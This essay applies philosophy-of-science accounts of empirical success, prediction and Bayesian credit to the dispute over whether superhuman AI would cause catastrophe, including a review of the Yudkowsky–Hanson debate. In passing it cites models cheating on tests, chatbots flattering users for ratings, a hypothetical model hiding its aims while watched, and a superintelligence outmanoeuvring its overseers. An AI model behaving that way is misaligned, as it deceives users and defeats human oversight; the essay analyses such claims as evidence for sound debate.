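# What counts as empirical success for rival hypotheses about AI catastrophe

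## The two sides and the idea of empirical success

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about whether AI systems much more capable than humans would cause a catastrophe, possibly one that kills everybody. Pessimists think they probably would if companies keep building AI with roughly current methods. Optimists think such a catastrophe is unlikely because ordinary training, testing and correction can make AI safe. Both sides say events have proved them right. Pessimists point to models that cheat on their tests (reward hacking) and models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples (emergent misalignment). Optimists point to models that do what people ask, and to progress steady enough to forecast. Whether any of this supports either side depends on what counts as empirical success for a hypothesis, which is an old question in the philosophy of science.

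Most of the evidence comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes how engineers make one. They arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into repetitive mathematical structures. Then they train the model for months, running fairly simple optimisation algorithms over trillions of words to refine the weights, which determine how the model behaves. An engineer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at 500 billion weights. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Since developers can't simply read a model's aims off its weights, they do much of this work by training the model, watching what it does, and training it again.

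### What each side claims

The best-known recent statement of the pessimist hypothesis is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the book that Kraus is reviewing. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their thesis is about artificial superintelligence, a system better than every human at almost every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds one with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They don't claim this about any existing system. Yudkowsky is extremely confident, and once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Many people could count as pessimists with much less confidence.

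The thesis contains at least four claims, and a person can accept one of them and reject the next.

One is about goals. A chess engine defends its pieces and lays traps as though it wanted to win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed means training it to want things in this sense, which has nothing to do with feelings. Businesses are already trying to build agents that pursue goals with less supervision, because such agents might be profitable.

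Another question is which goals training produces. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and humans ended up craving ice cream and Doritos. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI training. They think developers who reward helpful and honest behaviour will get a system with some other, stranger goal, which will look fine until the system is used in a new environment.

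Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on dates, but their argument depends more on the pace of progress than this suggests. They expect companies to automate AI research, so that each advance speeds up the next (recursive self-improvement). They also expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first system strong enough to be a point of no return. Kraus objects that they never explain why the break should be so sharp. He guesses that they have in mind something like the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

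The remaining claim is that people would have no chance to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, whose defects often show up only after launch, and to running nuclear reactors, where a reaction can outpace the operators. They also compare it to computer security, where an intelligent adversary searches for flaws, and in alignment that adversary could be the AI itself. They think the AI would win because it could think faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody else has worked out.

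Optimists deny all this and have their own hypothesis. They think people can train a system to do what they mean, find out by testing where it doesn't, and fix it before anything irreparable happens. They also think this will keep working as the systems improve. Their hypothesis, too, has several parts. On goals and training, an optimist can say that evolution is a poor guide, since no engineer paused natural selection to run test cases and make changes. On pace, the optimist needs progress to come in steps small enough for each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. On correction, the optimist expects trouble to be visible early and companies and governments to respond to it. Kraus raises all of these points against the book without endorsing the optimists' conclusion. He thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory, and he notes that today's chatbots sometimes encourage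 delusions or suicidal thoughts.

The two bundles have different weaknesses. The pessimist needs more or less the whole chain of four claims to be true. To illustrate, if each claim has a probability of 80 percent given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of about 41 percent, which no longer amounts to "probably". At 95 percent each, the total is about 81 percent. The optimist's difficulty is that catastrophe might be unlikely for reasons unrelated to training. Kraus suggests that a rogue system might fail because intelligence is not the same as power. Laboratories could tighten their security, and billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents would stand in its way. If such obstacles are what prevent catastrophe, the good behaviour of today's chatbots will have had little to do with it.

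So a success for either side supports only a particular claim in the bundle. If a model learns a goal that its developers never intended, that supports the pessimists' claim about training, but not their claims about whether progress will jump or who would win a fight.

### Success as Solomon defines it

In *Social Empiricism* (2001), the philosopher Miriam Solomon gives an unusually permissive account of success. *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* (Rolin and Wray 2008) summarises it closely before criticising it. On that summary, a theory has an empirical success when scientists use it to predict new phenomena, explain known ones, or control and manipulate natural processes. Solomon makes such successes the primary goal of science because they depend on the world outside the inquirers. Simplicity and elegance don't depend on it in the same way, and she values them only when they add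 to empirical success or bring convenience or some moral benefit along with it.

*A Brief Exposition of Miriam Solomon's Social Empiricism* (Roy, 2022) gives a shorter list, defining empirical success as predictive and technological success. It leaves out explanation, which matters here. Rolin and Wray give a page reference for the longer list, so that list is the safer guide to what Solomon meant.

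Solomon also thinks that an empirically successful theory can be false as a whole, though it typically contains some truth, which historians can identify only in hindsight. A pessimist or an optimist could therefore have empirical successes and still be wrong about the catastrophe.

The account is social in how it explains why scientists back one theory over another. Solomon calls anything that influences this choice a decision vector. Empirical decision vectors lead scientists to prefer theories with empirical success, and they include striking data and a scientist's fondness for her own data. All other decision vectors are non-empirical, such as pride, peer pressure, deference to authority, ideology and a taste for simplicity. Roy reports that Solomon puts the number of types at somewhere between 50 and 100. Solomon avoids the word "bias" because she doesn't think these influences are bad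 in themselves. The desire for fame, for example, can push one scientist to do better work and another to commit fraud. She cares about how the influences are distributed across the whole community. On her account, an individual scientist's only duty is to work on a theory that has some empirical success.

Solomon considers disagreement healthy when each competing theory has some empirical success, the empirical decision vectors favour the theories in proportion to their successes, and equal numbers of non-empirical vectors favour each theory. If one theory has six successes and its rival has two, the empirical influences should favour the first by three to one, while non-empirical influences such as pride and ideology should favour both equally. In practice the ratio is never this exact, because nobody has a unit for counting successes. Solomon judged that research effort was well distributed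 in evolutionary biology after Darwin published the *Origin*, and less well distributed in genetics before the discovery of DNA. The abstract for a 2022 symposium talk, *Commentary from Miriam Solomon*, states the rule in terms of each view's relative empirical success, so a theory's fair share also depends on how successful its rivals are.

The standard for consensus is much higher. Scientists should all settle on one theory only when it has every empirical success available in its field, and they should reopen the question once a new theory produces a success that the accepted one lacks. Agreeing before one theory has all the successes is premature and does damage, because funders then stop supporting the alternatives.

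Under Solomon's rule, a theory with some empirical success of its own deserves a share of research effort, even if it is the weaker theory, and a theory with none should get nothing. The definition of success therefore largely determines which theories get support. Critics sometimes say that the pessimists' theory makes no testable predictions. If that were right, and if prediction were the only kind of success, the rule would deny the pessimists funding. It would also deny funding to an optimist whose whole case was a hunch that things usually turn out fine.

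Solomon's list helps both sides. It includes explaining known phenomena, which helps the pessimists. When a model cheats on its tests, someone who never forecast this can still say that the theory accounts for it, because the developers rewarded a score and the model learned to pursue the score. The list also includes practical control, which helps the optimists. Developers who set out to make a model follow instructions and get one that does have successfully manipulated a piece of the world, even if they can't explain why their method worked.

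As Roy states Solomon's rule, once a field has a leading theory, a rival earns continued support only through successes that the leading theory cannot account for. Optimists can explain test-cheating too, by saying that the developers wrote a sloppy test and can write a better one. If both sides' explanations are good, the cheating alone gives a funder no reason to keep supporting either side alongside the other. Some philosophers are stricter still, and give a theory little or no credit for results it explained only afterwards.

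### What her critics say

Rolin and Wray think that Solomon demands too little of individual scientists. She argues that influences such as pride and ideology can be useful because they spread scientists across several promising theories. She concludes that a theory of good science should not limit how these influences sway any one scientist. Rolin and Wray reply that this would follow only if the influences were always useful, and Solomon admits that they aren't.

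Rolin and Wray replace her single duty with an idea from the philosopher Michael Williams. Scientists may hold a view without first producing evidence for everything in it, but when somebody challenges the view with a proper argument, they have to defend it or revise it. This obligation covers their non-empirical reasons too. Rolin and Wray argue that a community cannot meet it unless at least some of its members do. They ask the reader to imagine a field in which everyone accepts a hypothesis but no scientist can say why it is better than its competitors. They think nobody would call that field rational. They also consider the crew of a ship coming into harbour, a standard example of knowledge that no single person has in full. They say the crew succeeds because each member can answer for his or her own part.

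This seems right, and it applies directly to the argument about AI. If a pessimist says that the theory explains some bad behaviour, and an optimist asks why sloppy testing doesn't explain it just as well, the pessimist should answer. An optimist who cites a well-behaved chatbot should likewise address whether far more capable systems would behave as well. Solomon's rule would let both carry on working without ever answering these questions.

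Rolin and Wray also have a practical objection. Solomon gives science policy makers the job of balancing the decision vectors, and they doubt that policy makers could do it. Scientists seldom report their non-empirical reasons, and some hide their links to industry or to religious groups. Historians struggle to recover this information even long afterwards. One of Solomon's own examples is the religious beliefs of the captain of the *Beagle*, which she thinks played a part in Darwin's acceptance of evolution by natural selection. It is hard to see how a funding agency could act on something like that. And if individual scientists are unreliable judges, the individuals at the agency are likely to be just as unreliable. Solomon concedes in the book that identifying decision vectors is among the hardest problems her account faces.

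Roy adds that nobody knows what successes a line of research will have until somebody has done it. A funder can reward a theory's past record, but a new idea doesn't have one.

According to Rolin and Wray, a funding agency can still support minority projects that have some empirical success. "Plain old fashioned empiricism" is enough to justify doing so, and the agency need not know anybody's motives. That is a real loss for Solomon's system, but it makes the definition of success more important, because the agency then has only successes to look at.

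The historian Naomi Oreskes criticizes the standard for consensus in *The devil is in the (historical) details* (2008), saying that arguably no theory in the history of science has ever met it, including plate tectonics, Solomon's own model case. Wesloh goes through the example in a set of slides on Oreskes's paper, also titled *The Devil is in the (Historical) Details*. By the 1960s plate tectonics had successes with the matching features on separate continents, the data from the sea floor, the seismology and the magnetism of continental rocks. It had trouble with the internal structure and strength of the Earth, and with some persistent features of the continents, so it had many of the empirical successes but not all of them.

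According to Wesloh, Solomon answers that the goal is scientific success, not consensus. Solomon thinks scientists agree too soon, and so can accept a standard that hardly anything meets. Wesloh also quotes a milder version from 1994, on which consensus is appropriate if the chosen theory has greater empirical success than its rivals. One side of the AI dispute could win under the 1994 version by being clearly ahead, whereas under the 2001 version a single success that only the losing side could explain would be enough to keep the dispute open.

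Oreskes also thinks Solomon favours dissenters too much. People have used dissent as a political weapon against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer and that humans are warming the planet, and those dissenters did not lack support. Solomon replies that only productive dissent deserves help, meaning dissent that develops empirical successes the other theories don't have. Wesloh asks how anyone could recognise productive dissent except in hindsight. This worry is fair in the case of AI, where each side can describe the other as noise and some of the disputed successes are only months old.

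The philosopher Sharyn Clough challenged the notion of empirical success itself. According to Wylie's *A more social epistemology* (2008), Clough's commentary on the book criticises how Solomon characterises empirical success as a goal of science, and the distinction between empirical and non-empirical decision vectors. Clough's *Using Values as Evidence When There's Evidence For Values* (2020) argues that political values are themselves beliefs, which experience can support well or badly, and that including the well-supported ones can make research more objective. If so, some of what Solomon classes as ideology should count as evidence. Solomon questioned in 2012 whether values are beliefs of that kind.

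Even if Solomon is right about that, her list still brings in values because it includes control. Whether someone has controlled a system successfully depends on what they were trying to get it to do. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users because users gave flattery high ratings. A company that wanted high ratings has controlled the chatbot successfully, but someone who wanted honest answers would consider the same model a failure of alignment.

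## How a prediction earns credit

Solomon counts it as a success when a theory explains something scientists already knew. Many philosophers give more credit for an advance prediction, a claim that someone made before anyone knew the result and that the result could have contradicted. Fitting a hypothesis to a known result is called accommodation, and the worry is that a clever person can fit almost any hypothesis to almost any result. Philosophers have never agreed about predictivism, the view that predictions count for more than accommodations. Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* lists Leibniz, Popper and Lakatos among its supporters and Mill and Keynes among its opponents.

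### Popper and Lakatos

Karl Popper came to the question in Vienna in 1919, among admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. In the lecture *Science* (Popper 1957), he recalls telling Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case easily without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed the experience was now thousand-and-one-fold. He objected that Adler could have explained anything. By Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child both feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while the second needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue.

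Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends starlight, so that stars close to the sun look slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers can photograph such stars only during an eclipse, and Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919. Photographs with no shift would have refuted the theory, and Popper says everybody before Einstein would have expected no shift. He admits in a footnote that this is a little too strong, because classical physics can yield about half the effect. He concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who didn't hold the theory would have expected to fail.

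Popper also described two ways of avoiding the risk. Soothsayers predict things so vaguely that they can hardly be wrong. Other people make a testable prediction and, when it fails, add an auxiliary assumption to make the theory fit the result. By his standard, pessimists risk nothing when they say that AI systems will sometimes do things their developers dislike, and neither do optimists when they say that AI will keep becoming more useful.

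Popper's standard is less helpful to someone who wants to know how probable a catastrophe is. As Norton explains in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Popper thought evidence never gives a theory inductive support. On his view, a theory that passes a hard test has survived but is no more probable than before.

Failed predictions are also hard to interpret, because a prediction hardly ever follows from one hypothesis alone. Imre Lakatos gives a chemical example in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). Prout's theory implied that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5, but this refuted Prout only if their procedures had isolated a single pure substance, and Prout's theory was eventually accepted. AI experiments leave the same room for doubt, and sometimes the doubt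 will be justified. If a model behaves well in a test, a pessimist can doubt that the test revealed its aims, and if it behaves badly, an optimist can doubt that the test resembled ordinary use.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes over many years. A programme has a hard core of claims its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions they adjust when predictions fail. The main example in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos 1973) is Newton's physics, whose hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. An astronomer who found a planet off course would recheck assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or propose an unknown planet nearby, long before questioning the laws. Lakatos did not object to this, because he thought that every theory leaves some results unexplained and that scientists give up a theory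 only when they have a better one.

Lakatos cared about where adjustments to a theory led. In his 1968 paper, a series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new version rules out more than the last, and empirically progressive if some of the additional claims hold up. Otherwise it is degenerating. In Lakatos's telling, Edmond Halley watched a comet for a short stretch of its path, used Newton's theory to calculate that it would return in seventy-two years, and was right. Marxists, by contrast, predicted that the working class would become poorer in absolute terms and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, they explained each failure, and Lakatos complains that they made up every explanation after the event.

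This standard is easier to apply to the AI dispute than Popper's, since neither side is likely to abandon its core claims over one experiment. But it is also slower, because Lakatos says a young programme may need decades before it yields any new predictions. He also says people can honestly stick with a degenerating programme while they try to repair it, as long as they keep the record public. Since he sets no deadline, pessimists and optimists can always ask for more time, but anyone else can reasonably ask what new predictions their latest adjustments produced.

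### Results that went into building the theory

Popper and Lakatos both cared whether a prediction came before the evidence for it. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't account for, and general relativity accounts for it. If only the timing mattered, Einstein would get no credit for this, which is odd because he doesn't seem to have used Mercury's orbit to construct the theory.

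The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes how two of Lakatos's successors, Elie Zahar and John Worrall, dealt with this. Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a theory if it wasn't part of the problem the theorist set out to solve. His own example, Mercury's orbit, better fits a slightly different idea that philosophers now call use-novelty. A fact is use-novel if nobody built the theory to fit it, however long people had known the fact.

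Worrall developed use-novelty by looking at what a theory leaves open. For example, the theory that light is a wave doesn't specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can work out the wavelength by shining the lamp through two slits and measuring the bright and dark stripes. The completed theory then fits the stripes, but they give no support to the idea that light is a wave. They show only what the wavelength is if light is a wave, which Worrall calls conditional confirmation. If the physicist then uses that wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, the wave theory itself gains support.

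Old facts can also support a theory's core directly. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Copernicus could explain this with almost no added assumptions, because in his theory the Earth is a moving planet that passes others. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add smaller circles to the planets' orbits and adjust them to fit the observations.

Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, points out that Worrall offers two incompatible standards for whether a result supports a theory. One depends on whether the theorist actually used the result to build the theory, and the other only on whether the theory has a gap that the result could fill. The second is more practical for AI, since outsiders can't easily tell which results someone had in mind when they formed a view. For instance, the pessimist claim that training produces unintended goals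 leaves open which goals and how early they show up. On Worrall's account, a pessimist who fills in these details by observing a misbehaving model has learned which version of pessimism to hold, but has no new reason to be a pessimist.

Deborah Mayo thinks the way a hypothesis was built matters less than how easily it could have passed its test if it were false. She calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. In her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, someone averages a teacher's list of exam scores and proposes the result as the class average. They built the hypothesis entirely from the data, yet it has passed the most severe test possible, because a wrong figure would not have matched the list.

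Her contrasting example is a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. It found several strong correlations, but it had looked at so many pairs that some would probably have turned up by chance. The same problem arises when a researcher puts a model through hundreds of scenarios and reports only the three most alarming, or when a company reports only the three most reassuring. Readers need to know how many scenarios there were.

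Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explain the danger of accommodation through overfitting. Real data contain errors, so a good theory rarely fits them perfectly. A theorist who keeps adding details until the fit is perfect has fitted the errors too, and the theory will do worse on new data. Hitchcock and Sober use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives the data when its parameters are set to fit them best, minus the number of adjustable parameters. One more parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

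In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data before proposing a theory that accommodates it. If both propose the same theory, or if an observer can score both theories on fit and simplicity, it makes no difference that only Penny made predictions. If the observer can't see the theories or how they were formed, Penny's success is a reason to trust her theory more, because it suggests that she didn't overfit. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing in it guards against overfitting.

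### Whether timing matters

The opposing view is that timing is irrelevant and only the logical relation between evidence and theory counts. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions were well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them so much weight. John Maynard Keynes explained more usefully that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. Both that reason and the data then support the hypothesis, whereas only the data support one made up to fit them. A guess made without such a reason gains no extra support from coming before the data.

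The philosopher Colin Howson gives a simple case of good accommodation. Someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in the draws. The hypothesis comes directly from the data, but the data still support it very well.

In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) shows why it is wrong to hold that accommodated results, those a hypothesis was designed to fit, give it no support. Suppose a hypothesis predicts a long run of results and a scientist then modifies it to fit one more. If accommodated results gave no support, the modified hypothesis would have none, because the scientist designed it to fit all the results, while the original would keep all of its support despite fitting fewer of them. Dellsén also doubts that predicted results inherently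 give more support than accommodated ones, since it would be mysterious if the history of a hypothesis affected whether the evidence supports it.

Maher defends predictivism with a thought experiment about coins. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher's explanation is that the second person almost certainly has a reliable method, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2 to the power of 99.

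Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. We then have little reason to trust one person's prediction over the other's, because anyone can see the pattern. This suggests that the timing mattered in Maher's version only because it showed there was some pattern that nobody else had noticed. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that the order of theory and evidence matters, and treats Maher's position as a less well-formulated version of his own.

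Most philosophers now seem willing to accept weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable method or a lack of overfitting. Many scientists go further in practice. Schindler surveyed 492 natural and social scientists and 86 philosophers, and found that most of the natural scientists and philosophers preferred theories that had predicted new results, but the social scientists did not.

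Dellsén adds that accommodation also has an advantage. Someone who has predicted a result has a motive to manipulate the data, whereas someone who builds a hypothesis around existing data had no such motive when the data were collected. Popper's lecture has an epigraph from Trollope about a Mr Turnbull, who had predicted evil consequences and was now doing his best to bring them about. This is also a reasonable worry about AI experiments whose designers have already said publicly what they expect to find.

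Opponents of predictivism are right that the date of a prediction doesn't change how evidence logically bears on a hypothesis, but for AI the date still matters a good deal. Einstein's equations give the same answer for how far starlight bends no matter who does the calculation or when. The pessimist and optimist hypotheses are stated in words, and nobody can calculate from them how likely a model is to cheat on a test. If someone works out what their hypothesis implies only after seeing the result, the result will probably influence their answer, so a forecast dated before the result is better evidence of what they expected.

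### Bayes' rule and the size of the credit

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should move someone from one hypothesis towards another. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. An observation is discriminating evidence when this ratio is far from 1. If people already know the result, each probability must be the one a person would have assigned without knowing it.

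The numbers in these illustrations are invented. Suppose someone gives the pessimist hypothesis a probability of 20 percent and the optimist hypothesis 80 percent, ignoring the positions in between. The odds for the pessimist hypothesis are then 0.25. A new model cheats on a test. Pessimists would have given this a probability of 0.95, and optimists, who know that many tests are sloppy, would have given it 0.80. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so the odds rise to about 0.30, which is a probability of about 23 percent. The pessimists' confident prediction was right, but their hypothesis gains only about three percentage points because the optimists also expected the result.

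Suppose instead that a more capable model does a year of difficult work and follows its instructions faithfully. Pessimists would have given this a probability of 0.50 and optimists 0.90. The likelihood ratio is about 0.56, so the odds of the pessimist hypothesis fall to about 0.14 and its probability to about 12 percent. This result moves the odds much further than the cheating did, although it is compatible with pessimism.

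Ten independent cases of cheating, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would together raise the probability of the pessimist hypothesis from 20 percent to about 58 percent. But results from ten models trained and tested in similar ways aren't independent, so the later cases add much less than the first. Adler's thousand cases had a related problem, since he had interpreted each one using the theory it was supposed to confirm.

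The same rule explains why vagueness limits the credit a hypothesis can earn. The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all the possible results must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that fits every result can't make every result likely. Suppose a pessimist can explain good and bad behaviour equally well, and so gives each a probability of 0.5, while an optimist gives good behaviour 0.6 and bad behaviour 0.4. Suppose also that the pessimist's hypothesis starts with a probability of 20 percent and the optimist's with 80 percent. The pessimist's then rises to about 24 percent if the model behaves badly and falls to about 17 percent if it behaves well. A vague hypothesis can gain more than this if its rival confidently predicts the wrong result, but a pessimist who had confidently predicted the bad behaviour would gain even more.

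Howson argues that a hypothesis combined with an auxiliary assumption, even one added after the result, can't be more probable than the hypothesis alone. A pessimist might say, for example, that the model that worked faithfully for a year was hiding its real aims because it expected to be watched. If this assumption had a 25 percent probability given the pessimist hypothesis, the combination starts at 5 percent, not 20. If the combination gives the good behaviour a probability of 0.95, and pessimism without the assumption gives it 0.35, the weighted average is the 0.50 used earlier, so the earlier calculation already included the possibility that the model was hiding something. The combination rises from 5 percent to just under 6 percent, while the pessimist hypothesis as a whole still falls to about 12 percent.

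The pessimist hypothesis is less probable with the added assumption that models hide their aims than without it. Someone who forgets this will use 0.95 for the whole hypothesis and conclude that a year of good behaviour has raised its probability to about 21 percent. The assumption may be true, and it would start with a higher probability if the pessimist had argued for it in advance or if separate experiments had shown models hiding their aims. Optimists also make their hypothesis less probable by adding an assumption when they say, after a model has misbehaved, that the test was unrealistic.

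### Four questions for each case

These standards lead to four questions about any result that either side claims as a success.

1. Did anyone state it beforehand? The best answer is a dated text that the result could have contradicted. The credit belongs mainly to the people who wrote it, since others on the same side may have expected something else.

2. Did the rival expect otherwise? If both sides gave the result about the same probability, it favours neither of them, however striking it is.

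3. Does it follow from the hypothesis, or only from an auxiliary assumption? If an assumption does the work, something other than the result should support it.

4. Which component claim does it support? With the pessimists' four claims at 80 percent each, a result that made one of them certain and left the others alone would raise the whole chain only from about 41 percent to about 51 percent.

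## Sudden jumps or smooth progress

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimist, and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing on a blog about whether one AI could suddenly become far more capable than everything else. They debated in person in 2011 and kept writing until 2013, by which time the collected text ran to about 700 pages. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so fast that within weeks, or even hours, it would be far smarter than anything else. Hanson thought machine intelligence would make the economy grow very quickly, but he expected many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, so that no one system got far ahead.

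Evidence that Hanson was right counts against the pessimists' claim about pace, but it lends little support to the optimists' claims about training, because he wasn't arguing that ordinary training would make AI safe.

### Scoring the debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, and neither would say when. But they disagreed about several things that have since become clearer. In 2023 a pseudonymous reviewer on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk, reread their debate and scored these disagreements. The reviewer used what amounts to a likelihood ratio without numbers, asking for each disagreement whether the following fifteen years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

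Yudkowsky was much closer to right than Hanson about Cyc, a project to build AI by typing facts into a huge logical database. Hanson thought Cyc was promising and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no knowledge of the world, and suggested replacing all its English words with meaningless labels to see what it could still do. Today's language models learn from ordinary text and don't need Cyc. The reviewer admits that Cyc still has customers and that someone could insist it will eventually succeed, but thinks anyone who had believed Hanson would have been far more surprised by how AI developed.

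Yudkowsky also did better on brain emulation, scanning a human brain in detail and running the copy on a computer. Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely than human-programmed AI to come first. AI now looks much closer than emulation, but the reviewer gives Yudkowsky only a little credit because both men were very unsure about timing.

The next three items favored Hanson. Yudkowsky had argued that AIs would find it hard to share what they learned, because even two systems of the same design would, in effect, form their concepts in different languages. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, and sharing to become easier. Developers have converged on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. They can adapt a language model to handle images, or reuse what one network has learned in another.

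They disagreed in the same way about whether AI systems could share algorithms. Yudkowsky thought an AI's improvements to its own code would be hard to transfer to an AI with different code, so they would stay local. In practice, a better transformer helps with speech, images and text, and competing companies can all use it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky thought good algorithms mattered far more, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Hanson thought AI advanced when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in machine learning runs doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase, and much of the improvement in AI depended on this growth.

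The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but thought a reader who weighted the items differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Some disagreements were too vague to score. In 2017, for example, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky said this supported his view that an AI could do without humanity's accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that his own view had always allowed for narrow programs like this one. Language models, which are much less narrow, train on a large share of everything people have written.

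Other readers scored some of the same items differently. One gave Yudkowsky the point on sharing, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch and throw the old one away. Another pointed out that averaging two networks usually works only if they have the same early training. On computing power, a reader compared sending modern chips back to 2008 with sending modern research papers back, and thought the papers would have been more useful.

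Commenters had argued over the debate a year earlier, under Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how much AI would matter and how soon. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability, then projected forward to get a figure of around 300 years. One of those researchers had reported 5 percent progress in twenty years on one kind of analogy puzzle. Christiano tried ten such puzzles on an OpenAI model, and it got nine right.

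Christiano thought the evidence went against Yudkowsky on the central question of whether a small group could build an AI that took over the world, because AI development had become a billion-dollar business by 2022. The commenter habryka disagreed, arguing that small software teams often beat big ones. He guessed that nine well-chosen people from OpenAI could have worked 80 percent as fast on its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as the full team did. Ten months later another commenter, Zack_M_Davis, counted about 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view but said he had also expected some huge teams.

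This small exchange is more useful than the verdicts on who won, because Habryka had said what he expected and changed his mind somewhat when a later fact contradicted it. The verdicts depend heavily on which claims people count. Cyc and brain emulation concern how people would build AI, and Yudkowsky could have been right about both even if progress never jumped. Sharing, computing power and team size bear more directly on whether one AI could get far ahead of the rest, and Hanson has the better record on them. But evidence on these three topics doesn't show whether a large company could make a very fast jump after years of heavy spending.

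### Claims to a good record

Jotto999 complained in a post that Yudkowsky talked as though he had a record of good forecasts when he had hardly any that anyone could score. The post first said that Yudkowsky claimed to have a great record. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes forecasts about AI, objected that the quotations in the post didn't show this, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied".

The quarrel was partly about Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events and are scored on them. In April 2022 Yudkowsky mocked its forecasters for moving their date for an AI milestone in a predictable direction, and asked what the forecast would look like in three years. A month later the date moved closer again. Yudkowsky told Jotto999 that his own question had implied a prediction, and that it had come true.

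It is hard to give Yudkowsky much credit for this. The commenter Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, said that most Metaculus forecasters would also have expected the date to move up by five years at some point in the next three years. Metaculus's date for general AI later went from June 2036 to July 2043 within about two months, and then back to 2038, so someone who predicted a large move in either direction would have been right.

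The same standard should apply to Yudkowsky's critics. One of them published a list of Yudkowsky's dramatic failures, including an early belief that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. The critic said in the piece that the examples were cherry-picked, and later explained that they were the first that came to mind. Examples chosen this way can show that Yudkowsky was sometimes badly overconfident, but not how often. One of his defenders objected that people were counting his unscored failures while refusing to count his unscored successes. Another thought that anyone who opens up a new subject will make more mistakes than someone who forecasts the weather. That defense is a fair reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but it does little to justify adopting his probabilities.

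### Scaling laws and apparent jumps

Most talk of smooth progress goes back to scaling laws. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text falls along a regular curve as developers add computing power, data and size. For computing power the curve has roughly the form

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computing power and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, to take an illustrative value, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent, and a further factor of ten cuts what remains by another 11 percent. A company can therefore train several small models, fit the curve, and estimate the error of a much larger model before paying for it. This is a real advance prediction, since the large model could turn out worse.

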